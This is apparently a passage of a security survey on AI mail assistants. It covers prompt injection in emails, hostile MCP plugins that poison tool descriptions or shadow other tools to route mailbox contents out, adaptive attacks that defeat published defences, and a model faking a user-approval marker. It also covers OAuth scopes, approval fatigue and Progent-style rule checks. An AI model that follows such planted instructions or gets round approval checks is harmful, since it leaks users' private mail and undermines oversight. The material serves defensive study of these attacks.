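Companies train models to ignore planted instructions, and there is some good evidence that this works. Attack success rates have fallen even on the same test, which matters because comparisons between different tests are unreliable. The Decoder reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. On the larger collection in the September card, the success rate was 6.5% against Fable 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. No attack succeeded in the Trajectory Labs test that Willison described, which also suggests that the training works.

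The 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered without a successful attack may be the best evidence of all, because they came from an attacker that succeeded in most of its attempts overall. But the cybersecurity filter decided whether Fable 5.1 or Opus 4.8 answered each request. If the filter tended to remove the requests with the most dangerous attacks, Fable 5.1 had an easier set. The published figures don't show whether it did.

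The main counterargument comes from David C, who wrote for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025 that a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. Training makes a model less likely to treat an email as an instruction, but does not rule it out. David C therefore thinks the flaw may never be fully removed. The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded much the same in December.

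A falling success rate doesn't refute this argument, because the argument is about guarantees. But even if the argument is right, the rate could fall too low to matter, since plenty of software is safe enough in practice without a proof. The disagreement is over whether a rate that is low in a test will stay low against a determined attacker.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., October 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence had success rates above 90% against most of them. Anthropic cites the paper when it warns that fixed collections of attacks can give a false sense of security.

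Anthropic's own results include an even better-controlled example, in which only the attacker changed. On the same 40 coding scenarios and with the same number of tries, the earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of attempts against Opus 5, and the stronger version succeeded in 90.93%. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 0.3% to 19.47%. Both models would have seemed fairly safe from the earlier results alone.

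Anthropic considers these conditions unrealistically favorable to the attacker. Shade trained on the same scenarios used in the test and had 200 attempts at each. Anthropic argues that a real attacker doesn't know exactly how the target has set up its assistant and risks detection with every attempt.

For a mail assistant this is only partly reassuring. Many of these products are on public sale, so an attacker can open an account, fill a mailbox and practise on it without sending the victim anything. Radware's researchers refined ShadowLeak in roughly this way. The attacker can't copy the victim's mail or know what the victim will ask, which probably lowers the success rate but doesn't limit the number of practice attempts. The contestants in LLMail-Inject averaged about 248 submissions each, so Shade's 200 attempts are a plausible number for a motivated person.

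A perfect test result doesn't show that a defence outside the model will stop other attacks, and the same is true of a trained model. Zhao and colleagues added a filter for incoming text and a set of rules that could block a tool call or send it to a person for approval. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the attack success rate fell to 0%. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted nine of 899 tool calls. But the researchers had written seven of the rules specifically for the resources in their test, and they say the result doesn't show general protection. They did not then try new attacks designed to get around the rules.

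Current evidence suggests that training can stop most hostile emails, including nearly all of those that attackers wrote for another model. It doesn't support relying on training alone when giving an assistant free use of a mailbox. In its browsing products, Anthropic supplements training with probes on incoming text and, in auto mode, a check on outgoing actions. Chen and colleagues found in their own tests that safety instructions in the prompt gave limited protection, and they recommend controls outside the model that restrict what an agent can do.

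## Tests of hostile plugins, of store review and of users' ability to spot them

In the tests above, no plugin was hostile and the attacker could only send messages to the user. Other researchers have built hostile plugins and measured what they can do once installed. Most of this work uses MCP servers, which anyone can publish.

### Description, code and results

When a user connects an MCP server, the assistant loads a name, a description and a list of inputs for each tool the server offers. The model uses this text to decide which tool to use, and it can't check the text against the code. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to abuse this. A restaurant-booking tool might request health details, supposedly because of allergies, and the model might supply them. Another tool might be described as a security check that the results of every other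 tool must pass through. If one of those tools reads mail, the hostile plugin receives the mail.

The user may see none of this, because the assistant may show people a shortened description while the model gets the full one (Song, Shen and colleagues, *Beyond the Protocol*, 2025).

The model can't see the code that runs when it calls a tool, and the publisher of postmark-mcp hid the extra address in that code. A server on the user's computer can do damage before the model calls any tool, because its startup code runs first. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) notes that such servers lack the permission checks that phones apply to running apps.

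A tool's result, the text it returns to the model, can contain prompt injection just as an email can. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a note-taking tool saves a note correctly, then returns a result containing an instruction to email the note to an outside address. The note-taking plugin doesn't need permission to send mail, because the assistant uses a different plugin to send it.

### How a hostile plugin reaches mail it has no permission to read

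Suppose a user has connected a Gmail plugin and a weather plugin to the same assistant, and the weather plugin is hostile. It has no token for the mailbox, so Google would refuse any request it made. But the model reads text from both plugins together, and the attack can go through the model:

1. The weather plugin's description or result convinces the model that it needs something from the mailbox.
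2. The model calls the Gmail plugin, which has a valid token, and Google returns the messages.
3. The model copies text from those messages into an input for the weather tool.
4. The weather plugin's code sends that input to its developer.

Google's token check works correctly but doesn't stop this attack, because an authorised plugin made the request. One of MCP's design principles is that the assistant application should pass each server only what it needs. This doesn't help much either if the model fills in the inputs, because the model has been misled about what the weather tool needs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, concludes that an attacker who manipulates an assistant gains the combined powers of all its tools. In Willison's terms, the weather plugin supplies both the untrusted content and the outbound channel, and the Gmail plugin supplies the private data.

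A hostile plugin may do harm even if the user never uses it. *MCPXKIT* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes "shadowing", in which one tool's description changes how the model uses another tool. The description has this effect as soon as the assistant loads it, so a plugin that someone installed and forgot can still interfere with their mail.

### How often the attacks worked

Zhao and colleagues sorted attacks into 12 categories by the part of an MCP server that carries them, and built one hostile server for each category. They used three assistant applications (Claude Desktop, the code editor Cursor and one built with the open-source framework fast-agent) and five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They ran the tool-based attacks on ten combinations of application and model, with 15 new conversations for each.

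Song and colleagues defined four types of attack and tested three of them on five models, with 30 attempts at each attack on each model. They left out the "rug pull", in which an update makes a harmless plugin hostile, because the attack works like the others after the update. Guo and colleagues covered the most attack types, 31, but calculated each success rate from only ten runs.

| Study | What the hostile plugin did | Attempts | Success rate |
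|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Misled the model through a tool's description | 150 | 89% |
| | Ran hostile code inside a tool | 150 | 100% |
| | Returned a hostile result | 150 | 100% |
| Song and colleagues | Misled the model through a tool's description | 150 | 64% |
| | Made the model misuse another plugin | 150 | 52% |
| | Fetched hostile text from an outside source | 150 | 81% |
| Guo and colleagues | Changed the use of another tool (shadowing) | 10 | 80% |
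| | Replaced a legitimate tool | 10 | 100% |
| | Returned a hostile result | 10 | 90% |
| | Combined two tools that seem harmless separately | 10 | 30% |

The 100% rate for hostile code is unsurprising because the model has no chance to refuse. It calls a tool that appears to do what the user wants, but the tool's code also does something else. None of the applications checked whether a tool's behaviour matched its description.

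Zhao and colleagues attribute the 100% rate for hostile results to applications that passed results to the model unfiltered and to models that relayed the harmful content to the user. This rate also calls for caution, because getting a model to repeat something false is probably easier than getting it to send someone's mail to a stranger.

The success of attacks through descriptions depended on both the model and the application. With GPT-4o, every attack failed in Cursor but succeeded in fast-agent. When the researchers gave fast-agent the standing instructions that Cursor gives its models, GPT-4o's rate of following the attacks fell from 100% to 6.7%, or one conversation in 15. The same instructions did little to protect the other models, which followed the hostile description in Cursor at least 93% of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that instructions that protect one model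 will protect another.

The attack in Song and colleagues' study that is most relevant to mail is the one in which a hostile plugin makes the model misuse another plugin. Its success rate averaged 52% but ranged from 0% for GPT-4o, which refused every time, to 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Song and colleagues conclude that models that are better at using tools tend to be more vulnerable, and they attribute the low rates for Llama 3.1 mostly to its poor tool use. That explanation fits the attacks through descriptions, of which Llama followed 10% and refused only 13%, but not the attacks on other plugins, 77% of which it explicitly refused.

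Guo and colleagues' rates are useful mainly for showing large differences between attack types. With ten runs, a measured rate of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%. Guo and colleagues also don't identify the model they tested. They repeated the replacement attack with four existing tools, and the model chose the hostile substitute 80% to 100% of the time.

None of these studies measured how often a hostile plugin could steal messages from a working mailbox. Song and colleagues describe attacks that target cryptocurrency transfers and passwords for online services, or that falsify a price. The researchers also wrote the hostile plugins themselves, so the rates apply only to those examples and not to the plugins that criminals publish. The two larger studies tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones resist hostile emails much better.

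Some of that resistance probably extends to hostile descriptions and results. But attacks through tampered tools were more effective in Chen and colleagues' tests, so rates measured with hostile emails may understate the risk from hostile plugins. The findings about code apply to mail more directly, because they don't depend on which model reads the messages.

### What scanners and store reviewers catch

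A scanner is a program that inspects a plugin for signs of attack before anyone uses it. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 hostile MCP servers, ten for each of their categories, and ran two popular scanners on them. One of the scanners, mcp-scan, detected four of the 120, all with hostile tool descriptions. It mainly examines descriptions and the flow of data between tools, so it would be a poor defence against a plugin like postmark-mcp, whose hidden address was in the code.

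AI-Infra-Guard, made by the Chinese company Tencent, uses a language model to read the code and settings as well. It detected seven of the ten servers with hostile code in a tool, but only four of the ten with hostile descriptions and two of the ten with hostile results. A model that judges whether text is manipulative can be misled by that text.

The test included no harmless servers, so it doesn't show how often the scanners raise false alarms. The generator also assembled the 120 servers from a small stock of parts, including ten hostile tools, so a scanner that missed one part might miss every server that contained it.

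The scanner mcp-scan has to start a server to inspect it, which gives hostile startup code a chance to run before the scan has finished. Another scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, took about ten minutes and $0.50 per server, which Zhao and colleagues consider costly, but this seems affordable for a company that runs a plugin directory. At that price, one scan of all 21,643 servers that Kraishan counted in the public registry would cost about $11,000. Rescanning after every update would cost more, but would address the problem that approvals go out of date.

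Directories have done much less than this. Song and colleagues submitted a test server to Smithery, MCP.so and Glama. It offered a weather tool that called a disguised second function, and its documentation said that it simulated malicious behaviour. All three directories accepted it, and Glama labelled it safe to use. For ethical reasons the second function did nothing harmful, so a scanner that looked only for harmful actions would have been right to pass it. None of the directories acted on the documentation, but the test can't show whether they would have caught working malware.

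OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* reports that, in a larger trial, nine of 11 MCP marketplaces accepted a malicious server without review. OX has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells security software, but Song and colleagues, who had no such interest, got a similar result.

These directories generally link to code on GitHub and don't keep a copy of it, so the developer can change what users download without submitting anything new. Microsoft's store had a similar problem with AgreeTo.

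Google checks more than the MCP directories do. *XSS Vulnerabilities in Cloud-Application Add-Ons* reports that Google staff manually verify add-ons that request sensitive permissions. According to Google's *Authorization scopes for Editor add-ons*, add-ons that request the most restricted permissions, called restricted scopes, must meet further requirements before publication. *Is It Safe to Share Your Files?* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that Google did not require further code audits once an add-on had passed its first review, and that users got no notice when only the code changed. It also found that add-ons an organisation published privately for its own staff needed no review.

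An attacker might also take over an add-on that Google has approved. In *Understanding DevOps Security of Google Workspace Apps*, Wan, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined 5,300 add-ons that had passed Google's review and found that 274 exposed their source code. Of these, 96 also revealed secret keys, such as those for the developer's database, and 49 let outsiders change the project or release a new version. Those 49 were fewer than 1% of the add-ons examined, but anyone who found one could have sent hostile code to all its users under the original developer's name. Wan and colleagues reported the flaws, and Google has since disabled some of the features involved.

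### Plugins that ask for more than they need

Several studies have compared what plugins request with what they need, but none has done so for a large sample of mail plugins.

The newest measurement, *MAP* (2026), examined 254 MCP servers that connect assistants to databases, and compared the privileges in their setup instructions with the operations in their source code. It found that 207 (81.5%) requested more than their code used, and 47 explicitly requested full control of the database. This is firmer evidence than Li and colleagues' estimate for workplace apps, because the researchers could read the code. An older study, *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016), found unneeded permissions in 64 of 100 Google Drive apps.

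It is reasonable to expect a similar pattern among mail plugins, but the percentages can't be applied to them directly. Database owners can usually create an account with exactly the rights a program needs. Gmail's permissions don't always allow this. For example, they can't limit the travel feature to the flight confirmations it needs.

*Security study based on the Chatgptplugin system* (2025) found that 47.9% of the ChatGPT plugins it examined did not state a scope or left it empty. Nobody can tell from these plugins' listings whether they ask for too much access.

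A count of permissions also shows only what a plugin could do. In a 2024 study, Wan and colleagues collected the permissions of all 4,732 add-ons in Google's marketplace and concluded that about 70% were potentially vulnerable to at least one of the study's attacks. Most of that figure comes from add-ons that can view files. Only 305, or 6%, had permission to send email, and the researchers did not claim that any of these were malicious. In their own test workspace, however, an add-on used this permission to email a private file to an outside address and then moved the sent message to the trash.

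A narrow permission protects the user only if the platform enforces it. Wan, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Scope*, tested add-ons for Google Workspace and Microsoft OneDrive and found 41 functions that let an add-on exceed its permissions or those of the user who installed it. The flaws were in services for documents, spreadsheets, forms and stored files, so they aren't evidence that Gmail or Outlook has the same problem.

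Users have recently gained some power to refuse excessive permission requests. Google (2025) required that, after 1 December 2025, add-ons running on developers' own servers let users grant only some of the requested permissions. It scheduled a similar change for add-ons to its document editors for the same month. But users will refuse a permission only if they notice that the plugin doesn't need it.

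### What users notice

Song and colleagues built an imitation plugin directory with 13 MCP servers, four of them hostile, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a trip-planning assistant. The participants included students, researchers, developers and security specialists, and 18 of them were already somewhat familiar with MCP. They chose about three servers each, and 15 of the 20 chose at least one hostile server.

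A person who picked three of the 13 servers at random would have a 71% chance of including a hostile one, so the participants' 75% was about what chance would produce. With only 20 people, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 91%, but the study found no evidence that their judgement protected them. One participant said they paid more attention to what the servers could do.

The researchers then told the participants that four servers were hostile and asked them to identify the four. One person found all four, and eight found none. Participants found 1.15 on average, slightly below the 1.23 expected from naming four at random, although some may have named fewer than four.

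Security experience made a large difference. The six participants who worked in security found 13 of a possible 24 hostile servers between them, while the other 14 found 10 of a possible 56. Most participants looked for clues in the servers' source code, which they could download. People who connect a remote mail plugin usually can't download its code.

At least 14 of the 20 also said that star ratings, verification badges and a platform's assurances made them more trusting. That trust seems misplaced, given that Glama labelled the researchers' test server "safe".

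The largest study of people's own accounts, *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, is older and covers apps of every kind. In 2021, Balash and colleagues asked 214 people to install a browser extension that listed the apps linked to their Google accounts. They found third-party apps on 143 of the accounts, an average of six each. They then asked each person with apps about up to three of them. A third could not recall authorising at least one of the apps they were shown, and 49% had not known that at least one could access their account data.

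Many people also didn't know they had such apps. Of 95 participants who had earlier said they had never given an app access, or weren't sure, 52 had at least one. Some had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it still had access. About 80% of those with apps said they rarely or never reviewed them.

Some participants trusted an app because Google was involved, and one said access was "okay since Google was allowing it". Participants also tended to rate full access to Gmail as more necessary than access to their personal information, perhaps because a mail app needs mail. A hostile mail plugin would benefit from both beliefs, since its request would look normal and appear on Google's own page.

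The most common permission in the sample concerned Google Play Games, so these figures may not hold for mail plugins, which people might remember better because they use them every day. The survey also predates AI assistants that connect to a mailbox. Even so, 95% of participants said they would like a reminder to review their apps at least once a year, which suggests that many would check if reminded.

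## What narrower permissions and approval steps limit

A user who wants a plugin to see less mail can choose only from the permissions the mail platform offers and the developer requests. A narrow permission firmly limits what a malicious plugin can take, because Google or Microsoft enforces it whatever the plugin's code does. It protects much less against a hostile email, which makes an assistant misuse access it legitimately has. Developers have tried to reduce this risk by removing tools, asking the user before sending anything, and writing separate rules for each task.

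### The permissions on offer

Google lists 14 permission scopes for Gmail. Microsoft's Outlook add-ins declare one of four permission levels, while other apps request data from Microsoft accounts through an interface called Microsoft Graph.

| Access | Gmail scope | Microsoft Graph permission | Outlook add-in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers of all mail, no message text | gmail.metadata | Mail.ReadBasic | None |
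| The message in view | Scopes for add-ons that run inside Gmail | None | Read item |
| Reading all mail | gmail.readonly | Mail.Read | Read/write mailbox, which also allows changes and sending |
| Changing mail | gmail.modify, which also allows sending | Mail.ReadWrite, which doesn't allow sending | Read/write item for the open message, read/write mailbox for the rest |
| Sending | gmail.send | Mail.Send | Read/write mailbox |

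An add-in's level doesn't always show how much mail it can reach, because it can also ask for a token with wider access.

Google and Microsoft differ most in how they treat drafts. Every Gmail scope that lets an app manage drafts also lets it send mail, so a Gmail assistant that only prepares replies still has permission to send them. Microsoft separates the two permissions, so an app with Mail.ReadWrite can create, edit and delete messages but can't send any. Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for an MCP server that searches Outlook mail, explains that the server doesn't request Mail.Send because it only creates drafts, which the user then sends from Outlook. An intruder who took over that server could use its token to read and delete mail but not to send any.

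According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, any app that uses IMAP, POP3 or SMTP, the standard email protocols, must request the widest scope, whatever the app does. That scope covers the whole account and includes permanent deletion. Google tells other developers to request it only if they need to delete messages without sending them to the trash first.

Headers are less private than the text of a message, but they still show who writes to whom, when and under what subject line, which sometimes includes a login code. Some honest apps also need more than headers. Email Meter, which produces statistics about email use, requests Mail.Read because Microsoft's headers-only permission leaves out technical properties it needs to tell sent mail from received mail and to calculate response times. The company says that it never reads, processes or stores message bodies, but its customers have to trust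 it not to use the rest of its access.

### No limit by sender, label or age

No Gmail scope or Microsoft Graph mail permission restricts an app to one sender, one label or the past month. The gmail.labels scope lets an app see and edit the labels themselves, but it does not affect which messages the app may read.

A plugin can choose to read less mail than its permissions allow. Enprivacy's *Gmail (OAuth flow)*, a vendor's setup guide, describes gmail.readonly as the narrowest scope that includes message text. It acknowledges that this scope opens the whole mailbox and says that Enprivacy limits its own queries. Such a promise offers some protection while the company is honest and its token is safe, but an intruder with the token can ignore it.

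Access can be limited by mailbox. A token that one user grants normally covers only that user's account, and Microsoft has separate permissions for mail that colleagues have shared with the user. Organisations can also give an app access without a signed-in user. In Microsoft Graph, this access covers every mailbox in the organisation unless an administrator restricts it to chosen ones. If an administrator approves such an app for one shared inbox but forgets the restriction, the app can also access the chief executive's mail.

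A user can get most of the effect of a sender or label limit by creating a second mailbox, setting a rule that forwards only flight confirmations to it, and connecting the travel plugin only to the new mailbox. This is clumsy, but the mail platform would then enforce the limit.

### How many messages each limit would expose

Suppose a user has 30,000 stored messages, receives 100 a day and opens 20 a day. An attacker controls one of the user's plugins for 10 days and copies everything the plugin can reach. These invented numbers illustrate how much the plugin's permissions affect the number of messages copied.

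| Plugin's access | Message bodies exposed in 10 days | Exposed if the user revokes access after one day |
|---|---|---|
| Whole mailbox | 31,000 | 30,100 |
| Last 30 days only | 4,000 | 3,100 |
| Message in view | 200 | 20 |
| Headers only | 0 | 0 |

With whole-mailbox access, the attacker gets the 30,000 stored messages and the 1,000 that arrive during the 10 days. A 30-day window holds about 3,000 messages at any moment, but the attacker can collect 4,000 by copying old messages before they drop out of the window and new ones as they arrive. Google and Microsoft don't offer such a window, so something other than the plugin would have to enforce it. A headers-only plugin exposes no message text, but the attacker still learns the sender, date and subject of all 31,000 messages.

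The last column of the table shows how much revoking a token helps. Ending the attack nine days sooner saves 90% of the messages if the plugin can read only the message the user has open. Ending it nine days sooner saves only about 3% if the plugin can read the whole mailbox, because the attacker probably needs less than a day to copy the stored mail. Quick detection therefore does little to make up for broad access.

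The user also cannot rely on the token to expire, because many plugins hold a refresh token as well. Microsoft gives apps one if they request the offline_access permission, and its standard login library for developers requests it by default. A developer who never considers the question will therefore get long-lasting access.

Counting messages also leaves out some of the harm, such as the theft of password-reset emails. A plugin that can read only the message in view gets such an email only if the user opens it with the plugin running, and a headers-only plugin doesn't get the reset link at all. The 200 bodies in the table could also contain the text of many more messages, because replies often quote earlier mail.

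The table doesn't include attacks that use a hostile email against a non-malicious plugin. In these attacks, the attacker gets only what the assistant retrieves and sends out, which may be one message. A narrow permission still helps, because the assistant can't retrieve mail that its token doesn't cover.

### Google's reviews and Microsoft's new defaults

Google divides its scopes into three tiers, with stricter requirements for the higher ones. Apps that use only "non-sensitive" scopes need basic verification. "Sensitive" scopes require an additional check. "Restricted" scopes, which include those for reading all mail or all headers, require stricter verification, and developers who store the data on servers or transmit it must also undergo a security assessment. EmailEngine's *Gmail API Scopes Reference* identifies this assessment as CASA, an outside audit scheme.

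Scopes that cover only the message a user has open are outside the restricted tier, so developers who can work with one message at a time have an incentive to request less access and avoid the assessment. The assessment probably catches some careless developers, but an intruder can still break into a company that has passed it and steal a token without facing a new review.

For organisations, Microsoft has recently moved the decision to let an app into a mailbox from employees to administrators. An older Microsoft training page, *Implement and configure consent settings*, gives access to one's own mailbox as an example of what any user could approve by default. Microsoft's *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025) announced the end of that default. Between late October and late November 2025, Microsoft began requiring an administrator's approval before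 third-party apps could read mail, calendars or Teams chats, as it had already done for files that summer. *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) added contacts and tasks, with a rollout planned for June and July 2026.

This is probably the most important recent change to the platforms' rules, since users rarely review the apps they have approved. But it has several gaps:

- **Old approvals.** Users who had already approved an app can keep using it, so a plugin that someone connected in 2023 and forgot is unaffected.
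- **Other policies.** The rule applies only to organisations that let Microsoft manage their consent settings. This is the default for new ones, but an organisation with its own policy keeps it.
- **Personal accounts.** People with a personal Microsoft account have no administrator and can still approve Mail.Read themselves.
- **Popular mail programs.** Users can still approve six named mail apps, including Apple Mail, Spark and Thunderbird.
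- **Sending.** The list of blocked permissions in Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* includes Mail.Read and even Mail.ReadBasic, but not Mail.Send.

So under the default policy, an employee can't let an app see the subject lines of their mail, but can let it send mail in their name. Google also treats reading headers as more sensitive than sending, placing headers in its "restricted" tier and sending in the lower "sensitive" tier. This order makes sense for a plugin that can only send, since it has no mail to steal. It makes less sense for an assistant that also has a tool for reading mail, because permission to send then completes Willison's "lethal trifecta". Google and Microsoft assess what each app requests, but can't see which other tools the user has connected to the same assistant.

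Administrators can write stricter Microsoft policies based on who published an app, whether Microsoft has verified that publisher and which permissions the app requests. Microsoft's *Manage consent to applications and evaluate consent requests* recommends letting users approve only apps from verified publishers, and only for permissions the organisation has selected. However, a strict policy doesn't block a request that a more lenient policy still allows, because Microsoft evaluates each policy separately and a user needs only one that allows the request.

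Google Workspace gives administrators similar powers. In its guide *Google Workspace API scopes*, the vendor Opensense advises customers to check that a senior administrator has approved and restricted its app, and to consider logging the app's access.

Microsoft warns that blocking apps may lead employees to use accounts their organisation doesn't manage. Blocked users can't request approval unless an administrator has set up a way to do so. An employee who needs an AI summary quickly may instead forward the mail to a personal account, where none of these controls apply.

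### Permissions can't recognise an injected request

When an assistant tries to send an email, Google checks whether the assistant's token includes permission to send. The result is the same whether the user asked for the email or a stranger's message prompted it, because the request and the token look the same in both cases.

A user might ask an assistant with permission to read and send email to forward an invoice to an accountant, while a hostile email in the mailbox contains instructions to forward a contract to the attacker. No Gmail scope allows the first action and forbids the second. The user can withdraw permission to send, but that also stops the forward the user asked for.

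Even then the contract may not be safe, because read-only permission limits only what the plugin can do to the mailbox. The assistant could still pass the contract's text to a browsing tool or another connected plugin.

### Taking away the tools that send

An assistant can misuse only the tools it has. Proton Bridge MCP, a server by the developer Considus, connects assistants to the encrypted mail service Proton and has three modes. The read-only mode has no tools that change mail or files. The "organise" mode, which Considus expects most people to want, has tools for filing, labelling and drafting but none for sending. The full mode includes every tool.

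Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) argues that removing a tool is better than leaving it visible to the model and refusing calls to it, since a model may keep producing arguments against a refusal. This is only partly convincing, because those arguments have no effect if the server's code refuses the request whatever the model writes. The danger arises when whether the refusal applies depends on the model's output. Removing the tool avoids that danger and is easier for a user to check than a set of conditions.

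Hiding a tool from the model leaves the underlying permission in place. In "organise" mode the model cannot send mail through this server, but the server's own code still has a connection it could use to send. The mode would therefore not stop a malicious update, like the one published for postmark-mcp, from sending mail. Unique's server never receives permission to send, so its limit would hold against both prompt injection and a malicious update.

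For people who do want their assistant to send mail, Considus adds a rule about recipients. The server records where each address appeared. It allows mail to addresses from a message's header fields, such as the sender or a copied recipient, and refuses addresses that appeared only in the body or an attachment. The user can add exceptions in a settings file that the assistant can't change. This rule would block an attempt to forward invoices to an address given only in the text of a hostile email, even if the model followed the email's instructions.

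According to Considus' *How Proton Bridge MCP treats your mail*, the server refuses an address only if the assistant read it in a message body or attachment during the current session, so an address from anywhere else passes. An attacker who gets an address into a message header also counts as a correspondent from then on. The developer concludes that the rule narrows the easiest route for stolen mail but doesn't close every route. This is a fairer description than the journal article's claim that the rule "kills" the attack. Both descriptions are the developer's own account of the design, and neither includes measured success rates.

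The server also logs what the assistant changed or sent and what the server refused. The log includes recipients and subjects but not message text. It doesn't prevent a theft, but it could help an investigator confirm one.

### Asking the user before sending

Thirteen of the Proton server's tools need confirmation. Six send mail, three delete something and four make changes that are tedious to undo. The assistant is supposed to show the user the exact recipient, subject and text, then call the tool with a marker indicating that the user has agreed. Considus calls this step "a speed bump and not a wall". The model supplies the marker, so a model that has accepted an attacker's instructions could supply it without asking the user.

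An approval step is stronger if the application displays the request itself and waits for a click that the model can't make. Its value then depends on whether the person reads the request. Google Cloud's *AI security and safety* warns that users who trust an agent too much may approve harmful actions without checking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a related problem, "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them.

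The best figures on how often people approve permission requests come from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them. Most requests are probably harmless, and a careful person would approve those too, so this rate alone doesn't show that users approve requests without reading them.

In a more informative test, human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 (89%), according to Hyrax's summary of Anthropic's data. The testers blocked roughly 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level. This suggests that the later commands were no harder to recognise and that the testers had become less attentive. Anthropic used these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automatic mode, so it had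 some interest in results that made human reviewers look bad.

The 13.6% can't be applied directly to email. Approval could work better there, because a person who can't judge a line of code may notice at once that a message is going to a stranger. But the invoice fraud Sublime observed used a plausible address inside the victim's organisation, and a user approving the day's twentieth message could easily miss the fraud. There seems to be no published test of how often people catch a malicious request from a mail assistant.

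Hyrax also reports that the same coding users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, and infers that they read plans carefully but approve individual requests by reflex. Users may also reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, so the 39% does not measure vigilance. Still, it seems sensible to ask for approval rarely and only about things that matter. For example, a mail assistant could ask before writing to someone for the first time, but not whenever it replies to a colleague.

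An approval step also limits only the actions that trigger it. Showing the user a false summary doesn't require approval, and several of the researchers' demonstrations sent data out in an image address or a web request without asking the user.

### Writing new rules for each task

A permanent permission has to cover everything a user might ever ask for. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a system that writes new rules for each task, stating which tools the assistant may call and with what inputs. Ordinary code checks each tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows, so the assistant's model can't override the check.

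Suppose a user asks an assistant to do what Alice's email about the week's tasks requests:

1. A language model reads the user's request, but no mail, and writes rules that allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes new rules that allow the assistant to read recent mail and post to Slack. Because these would allow more than before, they need approval.
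3. The assistant looks up the user's Slack name, and the model tightens the rules so that messages can go only to that name. This takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails is hostile and tells the assistant to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the assistant to send email, so the code blocks the attempt.

In the last step the hostile email might also deceive the model that writes the rules, and that model might propose adding permission to send. Progent's protection against this is a comparison between the old rules and the new ones. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow, new rules *P*′ take effect without approval only if

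*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Between approvals, new rules can allow only calls that the old rules already allowed, so the assistant's permissions can shrink but can't grow. A solver, a program that can settle logical questions of this kind exactly, compares the two sets of rules, so the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the email was.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, mostly with GPT-4o, and on ASB, another collection of attacks on agents.

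| Test | Attack success rate without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many of their ordinary tasks as before. In these tests the system automatically approved every request for wider powers, to imitate a user who agrees to everything. The results therefore don't depend on anyone reading the requests, which matters because the testers in Anthropic's study performed so badly.

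Most of the benefit came from the rules the model wrote before it saw any outside text. When the researchers switched off all later changes, those first rules alone cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%. Refusing every request for wider permissions gave the lowest rate of the automatic settings, but it also prevented the assistant from finishing tasks like the one with Alice's email. No attack succeeded when a person checked the first rules and every expansion. Ordinary users would probably do worse, because that person was specifically assigned to remove inappropriate rules.

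Only 6% of the proposed rule changes in AgentDojo would have needed approval. This is encouraging, but the figure is a share of rule changes, not tasks, so it doesn't show how often a user would be asked for approval. Someone who gives an assistant vague jobs, such as dealing with the morning's mail, would presumably be asked more often.

Shi and colleagues also compared Progent with a defence that used a model to choose which tools a task needed and removed the rest. In their tests, this defence blocked more useful work and let through more attacks than Progent did. This was because it could only keep or remove the entire sending tool, while Progent can keep the tool and restrict the recipient.

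Results may well be weaker in a real mailbox. AgentDojo's attacks don't adapt to the defence. Shi and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack combined with user mistakes, and report that Progent still reduced the success rate substantially. On ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions that closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and a hostile plugin would try to imitate legitimate ones in the same way. The researchers eliminated these failures with handwritten rules, but few people would write such rules for their own mail.

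*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on similar grounds. It points out that people make mistakes when they write rules, and that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the system to loosen its own limits. Comparing the old and new rules prevents this loosening only if somebody refuses the bad request, so the rules can still loosen when approval is automatic.

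Progent doesn't examine what the assistant writes to its user, so it can't prevent a false summary. It also can't inspect what happens inside a tool. If an assistant used postmark-mcp to send a message the user had asked for, the rules would allow the call, and the package would then add its hidden recipient.

Some attacks also fit within the rules. If the user asks the assistant to answer a customer, the rules must allow an email to that customer. In the Slack example, the rule fixes the recipient but allows any text in the message. A hostile email from the customer could therefore contain instructions to include details from someone else's mail, and the assistant could send them in a reply that the rules permit. To stop this, a system would have to track where the text came from as well as where it is going.

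## Designs that isolate email content from actions

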